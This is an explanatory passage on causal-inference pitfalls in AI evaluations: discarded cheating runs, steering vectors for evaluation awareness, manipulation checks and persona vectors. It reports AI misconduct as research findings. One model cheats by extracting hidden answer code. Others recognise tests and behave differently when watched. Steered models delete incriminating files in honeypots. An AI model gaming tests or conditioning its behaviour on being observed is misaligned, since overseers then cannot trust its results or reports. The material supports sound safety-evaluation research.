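| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup.

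METR was estimating the ability of a single model, not comparing randomized arms, but again the model's own behaviour determines which runs an analyst would discard. In a hypothetical set of ten runs of a long task, the model cheats successfully six times, succeeds honestly once and fails honestly three times. Its success rate is 10% if cheating counts as failure, 25% if the six cheating runs are discarded and 70% if cheating counts as success. The 25% would be a good estimate of the model's honest ability if it cheated at random. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes attempts that would have failed, and 25% is too high. If it cheats in every run, discarding those runs leaves no data for the task. METR found that this happened for several informative long tasks, which helps to explain why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time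 work.

Unlike an incoherent answer, a cheating run has a result, since the model passed the test and METR knows how. The other two figures in the table are therefore meaningful without discarding any runs, though they answer different questions. The 11.3-hour figure is relevant to a customer who wants work done within the rules. The figure of over 270 hours is the task length at which the model passes the automatic checks half the time, by any means. It matters to someone worried about what the model will do to pass them, but it lies far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

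A cheating run doesn't show whether the model would have succeeded if it had been unable to cheat. This resembles censoring more than death, because the outcome is well defined but unobserved. In the example, each of the six cheating runs would have ended in honest success or honest failure, so the honest success rate is between 10% and 70%, provided the other four runs would have gone the same way. By the same logic, 11.3 hours and 270 hours or more are rough worst and best cases for the model's honest time horizon. They are rough because METR has to fit a curve to results from tasks of different lengths, and because of sampling error. METR doesn't regard any of its numbers as robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

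Discarding cheating runs would also affect a randomized comparison. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions influences how often models cheat. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns runs to instructions with or without a warning against exploiting the tests, and the warning halves the rate of cheating. If the researcher discards cheating runs, the group with the warning will keep more of the hard attempts on which the model would otherwise have cheated, so the warning may seem to make the model less capable. Discarding runs in which the model ignored the warning would cause the same problem, as would any exclusion based on a manipulation check. The researcher can instead compare the share of all runs that succeed without cheating, and report the cheating rate separately.

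METR could measure honest ability more directly by closing the loopholes it has found, rerunning the affected tasks, and keeping every new run. This would also replace the missing data on long tasks. It would work only if the model found no new loopholes, and the results would still depend on METR's ability to detect them.

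## Steering evaluation awareness: activations and manipulation checks

The treatments so far changed a model's instructions or training data. Researchers can also change a model's activations while it runs by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the activations in a chosen direction. They use steering to test how much a model's behaviour depends on evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is probably being tested. If a model behaves well only because it has noticed the test, steering it away from that recognition should make it behave worse.

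Researchers can record the activations of every run in such an experiment. Some of these recordings would make good moderators, but many others change when the researcher adds the vector and can serve at best as manipulation checks.

### A model trained to reveal that it expects a test

Nobody can directly observe whether a model classifies an interaction as a test, so Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model whose behavior reveals it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a model that writes type hints in evaluations but not in deployment. Type hints are optional notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable has, so they are harmless and easy to count. The model also learned to treat any interaction with a certain fictional evaluation company as an evaluation.

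Donnelly and colleagues trained a similar model. They generated 164,470 documents about a fictional family of AI models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The documents totaled about 90 million tokens, similar in size to Hua and colleagues' corpus. After training on them, the model began following the rule itself. Further training then stopped it from discussing tests in its reasoning, which left the sign as the only visible signal that it believed it was being evaluated.

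Hua and colleagues obtained their steering vector from pairs of prompts that state the situation outright, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". The vector is a difference of averages:

v = (mean activation on evaluation prompts) − (mean activation on deployment prompts)

Anything the two sets of prompts share cancels out. Adding a multiple of v steers the model towards evaluation, and subtracting it steers the model towards deployment. When Hua and colleagues steered towards deployment, the model wrote fewer type hints.

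The vector is the treatment here, type hints are the outcome, and any separate measurement of awareness, such as how often the model's output mentions a test, is a manipulation check. If someone used the same vector in a safety test, misbehaviour would be the outcome, and type hints on a few coding tasks would be the manipulation check, showing whether the vector had changed the model's evaluation awareness.

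Type hints are a better outcome than most because the training tied them to evaluation. But steering could also reduce them by making the model write more casual code. A researcher could check this by asking the steered model for type hints. If it still leaves them out, the vector is probably acting on coding style. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect.

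### Inhibiting evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a safety report, describes similar experiments on a commercial model that nobody had trained to signal its awareness. The researchers chose 14 vectors they suspected of representing evaluation awareness. Four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one describing a real scenario and one describing a fictional scenario. The other ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features. Researchers label these features by looking at the texts that activate them. One of these features is labeled "fake or suspicious content".

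They steered the model in the direction opposite to each vector, at every token position, and compared its behaviour with that of the unsteered model. The main test used 100 invented "honeypot" scenarios in which the model could do something unethical, such as deleting incriminating files while nobody is logging its actions.

| Test | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
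|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 0 to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

All 14 vectors reduced how often the model mentioned a test in the honeypots, but only some led to misaligned actions. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of the honeypots, slightly more often than the newer model did with even the most effective vector.

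The honeypot runs used a temperature of 0, at which the model always picks its most likely next token. The response to a given prompt is then nearly fixed in each arm, so one run per arm is enough to observe both of the prompt's potential outcomes. The unsteered model behaved well on all 100 prompts, so each misaligned action in a steered arm is an effect of the vector on that prompt. The rates may differ in other scenarios.

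Anthropic also steered with ten randomly chosen autoencoder features of the same length. These reduced mentions of a test less and caused no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the result. However, the random features are a matched control only for the ten autoencoder vectors. The four vectors from prompt pairs had different lengths, and one of them produced the report's main example, in which the steered model deletes incriminating files. A good control for each of those four would be a vector of the same length from a pair of prompts unrelated to testing.

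The researchers adjusted the steering strength by hand to get the largest effects they could without making the model incoherent, and they excluded garbled transcripts. The exclusions matter little because the unsteered rate was zero, so the two trimming bounds coincide, as with emergent misalignment, provided that steering never makes a transcript coherent that would otherwise have been garbled. The choice of strength is a bigger concern, because the largest effect out of 14 vectors at a hand-picked strength is likely to shrink in new scenarios.

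A vector might also capture something besides awareness, such as a tendency to behave ethically. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn calls the results very consistent with a model that takes its awareness into account, but notes that questions about causality remain. How much the effect matters may also differ between models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

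### Which activations steering can change

To explain why a steering vector works on some prompts and not others, we need variables that the vector can't have changed. A language model computes its activations in a fixed order, so we can work out which activations meet this condition.

Write h(ℓ, t) for the activations at layer ℓ and token position t. In models that write text from left to right, h(ℓ, t) depends on the layer below at position t and at earlier positions. It never depends on later positions or higher layers. Suppose a researcher adds a vector at layer 20, from position 50 of the prompt onwards:

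- At positions 1 to 49, no layer can change.
- From position 50 to the end of the prompt, layers 1 to 19 stay the same, because they compute their activations before the model reaches layer 20. Layer 20 and everything above it can change.
- The model then samples the first token of its response and reads it back in at the next position. If steering has led it to sample a different token, every layer can change from there on, including layers 1 to 19.

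Adding the steering vector only at position 50 of layer 20 can still affect later positions. At position 51, the layer 20 activation stays the same, but the layer 21 activation can change because it depends partly on the layer 20 activation at position 50.

The response therefore counts as post-treatment at every layer, even when the steered model happens to write the same words as the unsteered one. This gives the following rules for moderators:

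| Activations | Could steering have changed them? |
|---|---|
| Unsteered run, any layer | No |
| Steered run, prompt positions before the first steered one | No |
| Steered run, layers below the lowest steered one, within the prompt | No |
| Steered run, other activations within the prompt | Yes |
| Steered run, any layer, within the response | Yes |

Anthropic steered at every position, so in its steered runs only activations from the lower layers count as pre-treatment, and only while the model reads the prompt. Donnelly and colleagues steered six layers at once when they used one of Hua and colleagues' directions. They started at layer 8 to steer towards evaluation and at layer 20 to steer towards deployment, so steering towards deployment leaves more layers unaffected. The simplest approach is to run the prompt once without steering and use the activations from that run.

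When the treatment is a change to the prompt, whether an activation is pre-treatment depends on its position, not its layer. The notice about outside reviewers in the refusal experiment came before the user's request, so it could change every activation on the request. If the developer had put the notice after the request, those activations would be pre-treatment, although moving the notice would also slightly change the treatment. Fine-tuning can affect activations at every position and layer, because it changes the network that computes them.

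A probe is a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether, for example, the model represents its situation as a test. Its score on a steered run cannot be a moderator because it is measured after treatment, and at the steered layer it isn't even a good manipulation check. If the probe measures activations along a direction w, adding the steering vector λv changes its score by λ(w · v), regardless of the text or the model's later behavior. Grouping runs by this score will mostly separate steered from unsteered runs.

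The measurement in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) has this problem. They steer models to write texts for experiments on human readers, then score how strongly each text expresses the intended concept, since the same steering strength can give different results in different texts. The score is the average similarity between the activations and the steered feature's direction. But their formula uses the steered activations, so part of any increase comes from adding that direction rather than from the text. Computing the score from an unsteered model's activations as it reads the finished text would be a cleaner check.

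### Control runs as moderators

An unsteered run of a prompt can supply a moderator, but the analyst should not use the same run again to estimate the effect. Suppose the model refuses each of 200 prompts half of the time, with or without steering. The analyst runs each prompt once in each arm, groups the prompts by whether the control run was a refusal, and compares the arms within each group:

| Result of first control run | Refusals, steered | Refusals, same control run | Apparent effect | Refusals, fresh control run | Apparent effect |
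|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused (100 prompts) | 50% | 100% | −50 points | 50% | 0 |
| Answered (100 prompts) | 50% | 0% | +50 points | 50% | 0 |

The 200 prompts are all alike. But if the analyst uses the same control run to group the prompts and to measure the effect of steering, steering seems to make the model answer the prompts it used to refuse and refuse the prompts it used to answer. The first group has a control refusal rate of 100% because the analyst formed it from prompts that happened to draw a refusal in that run. A new control run of either group would give refusals half of the time.

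Grouping prompts by the result of a control run is legitimate, but using the same run to estimate the effects counts its random variation twice. More control runs reduce the resulting error but don't remove it. If the analyst groups the prompts by whether most of nine control runs were refusals, and then uses the same nine as the control data, the false effects are still about 14 points in each direction. A better method is to split the control runs in two, form the groups with one half and estimate the effects with the other. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses all the data.

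Fresh runs remove the bias, but a single run is still a poor guide to how the model usually responds to a prompt. Suppose the model refuses half of the prompts 20% of the time and the other half 80% of the time. Grouping the prompts by one run gives groups with average refusal rates of 32% and 68%, so a real difference between the two kinds of prompt will look smaller than it is. Grouping them by several runs per prompt would bring the averages closer to 20% and 80%.

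At a temperature of 0 the problem mostly disappears, because a control run gives nearly the same result each time. An analyst could therefore divide Anthropic's honeypots by whether the unsteered model mentioned a test, and compare how often the steered model misbehaves in each group. In one of the report's examples, the steered model misbehaved even though the unsteered model had not mentioned a test. Anthropic takes this as suggestive evidence that awareness can affect behaviour even when the model doesn't express it. Counting such cases across all the prompts would give stronger evidence than a single transcript.

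Activations on the prompt alone involve no sampling either. Anthropic compared them with activations on whole transcripts, using ten unsteered runs of each honeypot on an earlier version of the model. On whole transcripts, the awareness features were modestly more active in runs that mentioned a test, but that could be because they respond to the model's own words. On the prompts alone, they predicted mentions of a test less well, though still better than chance. They also weakly predicted misaligned actions in runs that didn't mention a test.

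This makes the prompt readings predictors of behaviour, but it doesn't show that they moderate the steering effect. Anthropic could test for moderation by checking whether steering against a feature has a larger effect on prompts where the unsteered model activates that feature strongly.

### Predicting where steering works

Tan, Chanin and colleagues looked for moderators of this kind in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They steered two chat models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as honesty or a wish for power. Their outcome was the logit difference, which is the model's score for the answer that shows the trait minus its score for the other answer. For each question, they steered the models at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a line to the logit differences, and called its slope the question's steerability.

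The logit difference comes directly from the network without sampling, so researchers can observe it for the same question with and without steering. This lets them measure the effect on each question, which trials with people can't do for each person. The effects varied widely. In every set of questions, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on some, and in several sets it did so on almost half.

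Part of the variation was unrelated to the traits. In some sets, steering worked better when option A showed the trait, and in others when option B did. Tan and colleagues had randomized which letter went with which answer, so the letter itself changed how well steering worked. This meets the stricter standard of causal moderation, which METR's result on task familiarity does not. Tan and colleagues also found that vectors transferred better to new prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. That similarity is pre-treatment too, because it is measured in unsteered runs.

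Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for predictors in the activations. They used 36 similar sets of questions and one model, Llama 2 7B. Steering moved about a third of all questions in the wrong direction, with a range of 3% to 50% between sets. Two measurements on the unsteered training examples predicted how well a set would do:

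- Directional agreement. Each training example has an activation for the answer that shows the trait and one for the answer that doesn't. Steering worked better when the differences between the two pointed in similar directions across examples.
- Separability. Steering worked better when the two kinds of answer formed distinct clusters along the steering vector. Braun and colleagues measure this by the distance between the two averages relative to the spread around them.

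The vector is an average of the individual differences, so it makes sense that it works poorly when those differences point in many directions. Both measurements are legitimate moderators, because the researchers take them before steering and test the vector on other questions. But each measurement has only one value per set of questions, so the sample for this comparison is 36 sets, not the thousands of questions in them.

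But good separation doesn't guarantee that steering will have an effect. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar steered models towards or away from errors such as ignoring base rates. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering moved the rate of these errors between 31% and 69%. In a version of the model trained to reason at length, steering moved the rate by at most 5 points and in no consistent direction, although a probe could still tell the two kinds of answer apart.

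*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a possible reason. It distinguishes concepts that are merely present in the activations from those that are also aligned with the model's output, meaning that moving along the concept's direction raises the probability of the right words. Across 24 families of concepts, the better aligned a concept was, the stronger the effect of steering. Where a concept was present but not aligned, steering had no effect, except in late layers where some alignment appeared. The paper measures the probability of particular words, so alignment may matter less for long agentic tasks like the honeypots.

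All these predictors require access to the model's activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it a long-term aspiration to predict from a description of a behaviour whether a model can be steered towards it. Researchers who want to steer evaluation awareness can at least measure agreement and separability on the contrasting prompts before steering, and report both for every vector, including those that had no effect.

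### What a passed or failed check shows

If a vector reduces mentions of a test, that reduction is an ordinary causal effect, like the increase in mentions in the refusal experiment. But it doesn't show that the model's recognition of the test fell by the same amount, or that this recognition explains any change in behaviour.

A model can mention being evaluated less often while recognizing evaluations more often. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But when the testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%, although the question itself may prompt a model to think about tests for the first time. Hobbhahn worries that any method for reducing awareness might just make it less visible. A vector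 that only stopped the model from talking about tests would pass Anthropic's check without changing what the model recognizes.

A failed check is also ambiguous, because the treatment may not have worked or the measurement may have missed the change. When Donnelly and colleagues told their model that it was being evaluated, the share of answers with the section sign rose from 5% to 94% on one set of harmful requests, but only from 0.2% to 0.4% on a set of agentic tasks. The statement may not have raised evaluation awareness on the agentic tasks, or it may have raised it without leading the model to add the sign.

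Donnelly and colleagues tested whether ten probes and two newer methods for reading activations could predict which answers would contain the sign. None did so reliably. The methods may be inadequate, or the sign may be an imperfect label for evaluation awareness. In either case, a low probe reading after steering is weak evidence that the model is no longer aware of being tested.

Passing a manipulation check is also weak evidence about the mechanism. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b with features related to either scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) or sycophancy increased evaluation awareness by a similar amount. A researcher who expected a scheming vector to increase evaluation awareness would see the check pass, but a sycophancy vector would have passed it too.

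In Anthropic's honeypots, too, passing the manipulation check did not guarantee a change in behaviour. Every awareness vector passed, and even random features reduced mentions of a test somewhat, yet many vectors caused no misaligned actions. Feldman and colleagues point out more generally that steering is rarely "surgical" and tends to change related features too. To show that a vector changes behaviour by changing awareness, researchers would have to treat awareness as a mediator, which requires assumptions that a manipulation check cannot establish.

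### Dropping participants who fail the check

Dropping units that fail a manipulation check can bias the estimate, even though the treatment apparently didn't reach them. *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that excluded people based on a check made after treatment. It shows that the bias can arise even if equally many people fail in each arm, because different kinds of people may fail in each, as with the balanced remark in the refusal experiment. Checking people's attention before the treatment avoids the problem.

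Aronow and colleagues also repeated a survey experiment about a nuclear strike on a terrorist weapons lab. Participants read that nuclear weapons would be as effective as conventional ones, moderately more effective or much more effective, and for the check they had to identify which of these they had read. Two of the arms had similar failure rates, 6.4% and 7.5%, but women made up about 25% of the failures in one and 64% in the other.

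The treatment also affected people who failed the manipulation check. Some had read that the advantage was moderate but remembered it as large, and their support for a nuclear strike matched what they remembered. The original study had dropped people who failed the check. With them included, support was practically the same whether the stated advantage was moderate or large. Aronow and colleagues consider this even stronger evidence for the original claim that Americans have few moral objections to using nuclear weapons.

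The practice continues in research on AI. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) ran four small experiments on how crowdfunding projects should disclose their use of AI. Each participant read a disclosure that was high or low in one respect and said how willing they would be to pledge money. As a manipulation check, participants also said whether the disclosure seemed high or low in that respect, and they failed if their answer didn't match their arm. The main results exclude the 52 of 318 participants who failed.

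| What the disclosure varied | Passed, high arm | Passed, low arm | Willingness to pledge among those who passed (high, low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of AI involvement | 87.8% | 86.8% | 1.9, 4.6 |
| Explicitness | 83.3% | 86.5% | 4.8, 3.2 |
| Authenticity | 87.8% | 76.9% | 4.3, 2.7 |
| Positive emotion | 86.8% | 73.8% | 3.2, 4.6 |

In this design, passing means the opposite thing in each arm. Someone who finds every disclosure inauthentic fails in the high-authenticity arm and passes in the low one. Imagine 100 people in each arm, with authenticity having no effect on anyone's willingness to pledge:

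- 70 people read carefully, always pass, and rate their willingness at 4.
- 15 people distrust every disclosure and rate it at 2.
- 15 people trust every disclosure and rate it at 6.

Dropping everyone who fails the manipulation check removes the distrustful people from the high arm and the trusting people from the low arm. Although 85% pass in both arms, the averages become 4.35 in the high arm and 3.65 in the low arm, a false effect of 0.7 points in the direction the researchers expected.

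Wang and Liang's effects are about twice that size or larger, and they report in a footnote that regressions on the full sample give highly consistent results. The published numbers support this, assuming participants rated their willingness from 1 to 7, as is common for such questions. Even if every excluded person had given the rating that would weaken the result most, the full-sample difference would still be −1.6 points for AI involvement and would keep its sign for explicitness and authenticity, though the effect of positive emotion could disappear.

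The exclusions probably didn't create the findings, but the full-sample estimates should still be the main results because random assignment justifies them without any assumption about who fails the check. The footnote also calls the question an attention check, which would measure how carefully people read. But the question measures how they perceived the text, which is what the researchers were trying to change.

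Analysts face the same temptation in steering experiments. Suppose a steered model takes misaligned actions on 8 of 100 honeypots and still mentions a test on 50 of the others. An analyst who drops those 50 because the manipulation failed will report a misalignment rate of 16% instead of 8%. Applying the same rule to the unsteered arm would leave fewer than 20 of Anthropic's prompts, presumably those that look least like tests. The two arms would then contain different scenarios.

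### Estimating effects with imperfect checks

Researchers often still want to know the effect on the people whom the treatment reached. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) shows how to estimate this effect from three checks, none of which needs to be accurate. The checks must be independent among treated people with the same true status (reached or not) and the same pre-treatment characteristics. For instance, a person's lucky guess on the first check must not make a lucky guess on the second more likely.

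Three yes-or-no checks can be enough because they give as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. The checks have eight possible patterns of results, and because the shares of those patterns add up to one, only seven of the shares are independent. The seven unknowns are the share of people whom the treatment reached and, for each check, the pass rate among those people and the pass rate among everyone else. Two checks would give only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

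Nakamura and Imai apply the method to an experiment in which people read ten tips for spotting false news and then answered three comprehension questions. About 82% passed each question, but only 66% passed all three. They estimate that the tips reached more than 66% of people. A rough calculation from the pass rates and correlations, which treats the three questions as equally good and ignores personal characteristics, gives about 83%. It also implies that about a fifth of the people the tips reached failed at least one question, so dropping everyone who failed a question would remove many people who had understood the advice.

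Their estimate of the effect on the people the tips reached is larger than the average effect on everyone, as expected if the tips did nothing for the rest. It is smaller than the instrumental-variable estimate, which counts everyone who failed a question as not reached and so divides the average effect by too small a share of people.

Researchers could also check a steered model in three ways, by having a judge look for mentions of a test, reading the activations with a probe, and asking the model afterwards. But these checks may well be wrong in the same cases. Six of the ten probes that Donnelly and colleagues tested were trained on transcripts labelled by a judge, so they may miss the same unspoken awareness as the judge. The method also assumes that the treatment has no average effect on units it fails to reach. A steering vector could break this assumption by making a model reckless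 without changing its awareness of the test.

With models, separate pilot runs are a simpler option, as they were for incoherent answers. A researcher can use them to find the prompts on which the steering vector usually changes the result of the manipulation check. The researcher can then estimate the effect from new runs of those prompts in both arms, keeping every run, including those in which the model still mentions a test.

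## Persona vectors: activation measures before and after fine-tuning

Steering leaves some of a model's activations unchanged, but all of a fine-tuned model's activations are post-treatment. The original model's activations are pre-treatment, and researchers who study persona vectors use both. They measure the original model's activations on a dataset along a chosen direction to predict how training on it will change the model, then measure the fine-tuned model's activations along the same direction to see how the model changed.

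### Extracting the direction

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy, malice or a tendency to hallucinate. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe it and adapt it to two further models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. It has four steps:

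1. Write instructions that call for the trait, in five phrasings, and others that call for its opposite.
2. Have the model answer 20 questions under each phrasing.
3. Have a judge model score every answer from 0 to 100 for the intended persona and for coherence, and discard answers that fall short on either.
4. At one layer, average the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers, and subtract the average for the opposite from the average for the trait.

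The third step discards runs based on what the model wrote, which would bias an estimate of the instructions' effect. This does little harm here because researchers use the vector for measurement, not to estimate that effect, and they test it on separate questions.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted working persona vectors after only 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model. But the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector from the end of pretraining (1 would mean the same direction). The procedure therefore gives different vectors for different versions of a model. In a before-and-after comparison, researchers should extract the vector from the original model and keep it fixed. If they extract it again from the fine-tuned model, the treatment changes both the vector and the activations they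 are using it to measure.

### Fine-tuning on answers that show the trait

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers train a chat model on answers that display a trait, then have a judge score the trait in the model's answers to new questions. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) did this for sycophancy and hallucination in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, using the original extraction method. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two models in a follow-up study by Chen and Arditi, as well as the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Trait expression was between 4% and 34% before training, depending on the model and trait, and between 89% and 100% afterwards.

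*Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests why a single direction might capture much of such a change. Fine-tuning can have the same effect as adding a constant vector to the activations in every run. If that vector is a multiple of the persona vector, training on the trait is equivalent to steering the model towards it.

### Two measures along the same direction

Let M₀ be the original model, M₁ the fine-tuned model and u the persona vector scaled to length 1. For a training prompt x with training answer y, write a(x, y) for M₀'s average activation over the tokens of the answer, and y₀ for the answer that M₀ itself gives to x. The first measure is the projection difference of the dataset:

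P = average over the training data of [a(x, y) − a(x, y₀)] · u

The second is the shift of the model. Write h₀(x) and h₁(x) for the activations of M₀ and M₁ at the end of a test prompt x, before either model answers:

S = average over test prompts of [h₁(x) − h₀(x)] · u

Subtracting the projection of the model's own answers in P can change which dataset ranks higher. Suppose one dataset's answers project to 3.0 on the sycophancy vector, but its prompts request praise and the model's own answers already project to 2.8. In another dataset, the answers project to 2.0 and the model's own to 0.5. The first dataset looks more sycophantic, but matching the second would require a larger change in the model's answers (P = 1.5 compared with 0.2).

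*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports that *Persona Vectors* found strong correlations between the projection of the training data and the later change in behaviour. *Where is the Mind?* also describes persona vectors as predicting and controlling the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces.

P can serve as a forecast because everything in its formula exists before training. A developer can compute P for ten candidate datasets and then train on only one. S contains M₁, so a developer can compute it only after training the model, and training on a different dataset would have changed its value. S is therefore a post-treatment variable, like the trait score. It helps a developer check what training did rather than decide whether to train.

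### Features of the dataset and features of the model

P is known before training, but it describes the treatment rather than the unit, so it isn't a moderator. The unit here is a copy of the original model, and the treatment is the dataset that the researcher assigns to it. All copies trained on the same dataset have the same P, so grouping copies by P means comparing treatments. P measures the type of treatment or its dose, such as the dose of sycophancy.

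The correlation between P and the trait score across datasets therefore resembles a dose-response curve, and other differences between the datasets can distort it. Datasets with a high P may also have longer answers or come from a different generating model. A cleaner experiment keeps the prompts the same and varies only the share of answers that show the trait. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting* (a different Chen), come close to this by making harmful examples 10%, 25% or 50% of the data in two real training corpora.

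A moderator would be a property of the starting model, such as how often it flatters users before training. To test it, researchers need several starting models trained on the same datasets, and they need to ask whether the change in trait expression depends on that property. *Alignment Forecasting* has such a design, with 17 starting models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. The task is to forecast whether fine-tuning will significantly increase a given failure, by more than harmless fine-tuning does. The best forecaster uses four numbers:

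| Signal | What it describes |
|---|---|
| How coherently the dataset pushes towards this failure | The treatment |
| The dataset's strongest push towards any failure | The treatment |
| How often this failure emerged in other training runs | The outcome being forecast |
| How often the starting model already chooses the bad answer | The unit |

Only the last is a candidate moderator, and *Alignment Forecasting* finds it a weak signal whose sign is hard to interpret. A model that often misbehaves may be easier to push further, but it also has less room to get worse, so this result isn't surprising. Differences between datasets mattered more than differences between models or failures.

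Given one case where the failure emerged and one where it didn't, the forecaster ranks them correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 65% for the best of the leading language models when simply asked for a forecast. Its average squared error is 0.134. This is a modest improvement on always predicting 22%, the approximate share of test cases where the failure emerged, which would score about 0.17. The outcomes are answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not match behaviour in conversation.

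Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found a stronger predictor in a narrower setting. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with an instruction such as "You love cats" writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" copy trained on those numbers comes to prefer cats too. Blank and colleagues computed a vector for each of 16 animals from the teacher's instruction and steered the untrained model with it. The student usually later learned to prefer the animals for which steering worked well (correlation 0.752), and it did not learn to prefer any of the four for which steering had no effect.

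Steerability depends on the starting model, but each animal also has its own training data, so in this comparison the unit and the treatment vary together. Training several models on the same animal's data would better separate the two, but not completely, because subliminal learning works mainly when teacher and student start from the same model.

Test questions can have pre-treatment features too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's activations on test prompts before fine-tuning it on harmful data, and used them to predict how well aligned its answer to each question would be afterwards. The activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. To show that the activations moderate the effect of fine-tuning, the researchers would have to predict how much each question's score changed from the original model's,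 since the model may have already answered some questions worse than others before fine-tuning.

### Screening data, and scores that change their role

Developers can also screen individual training examples by computing each one's projection difference and removing the examples with the highest values. But this creates a new dataset, and a developer has to train a model on it to find out whether the removed examples mattered.

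Xiao and Aranguri ran this test on the training data of OLMo 2, an open model. After a late stage of training that teaches models to prefer one answer over another, OLMo 2 began to comply with some harmful requests when the user added a harmless condition such as a word limit. For each of 378,341 training pairs, they subtracted the original model's activations on the rejected answer from those on the accepted answer. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the direction of the unwanted change. Retraining without the top-ranked pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, and retraining with the accepted and rejected labels switched in those pairs reduced it by 78%.

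The difference for each pair is known before any training, but the direction of the unwanted change is known only afterward, because it comes from the trained model's answers. The ranking is therefore post-treatment with respect to the first training and couldn't have been used to forecast its result. But it is fixed before the retraining, where the edited dataset is the treatment, so retraining can test it fairly.

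Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, also scored examples using a model that had already become misaligned. A model trained on their full dataset of 5,900 pieces of bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed this rate, while removing the highest-scoring 20% lowered it to about 40% and removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised it to almost 55%. The scores worked best on the model they were computed from and less well on others. The effect of a dataset feature therefore depends on the starting model, which makes the starting model a moderator, although nobody has yet identified which of its properties is responsible.

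### The shift as a manipulation check

If researchers train a model to be sycophantic and its activations don't move along the sycophancy vector, the training may have failed or worked in another way, so S is a useful manipulation check. But S compares a model before and after fine-tuning, and some of the change may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the trait data. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, pushed models towards 24 traits, one at a time, and found that the models also changed in characteristic ways that did not depend on the trait. The effect of the trait data is the shift in a model trained on them minus the shift in a model trained on neutral data. Blank and colleagues included such a control by training students on numbers from a teacher without a preference. These students' activations moved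 only slightly in the direction of the animal vectors.

Failing the check isn't a good reason to drop a model. Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 of 240 runs because the intended trait had not moved far enough. In the remaining runs, other traits typically moved about a quarter as much as the intended one, and they moved more when it did. Excluding the failures probably overstates the side effects a developer should expect before knowing whether an attempt will succeed. The average across all 240 runs would apply to that developer.

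### Correlation, steering and mediation

Suppose researchers train three copies of a model on data in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the answers are sycophantic. The models' activations shift along the sycophancy vector by 0, 1 and 2, and their trait scores are 10, 45 and 80. The shift might be what raises the scores, or it might be a by-product of training while some other change in the network causes the sycophancy. The correlation would be perfect either way, because the training data affects both the shift and the score. Moving the third model's activations back by 2 could distinguish the two cases. The score should fall to about 10 if the shift accounts for the whole effect of the training data, and stay near 80 if the shift is a by-product.

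The correlation is even weaker evidence of mediation if researchers measure the activation shift over the models' answers instead of the prompts. Processing flattering text produces activations typical of flattery, so the supposed mediator would partly be a second measurement of the outcome.

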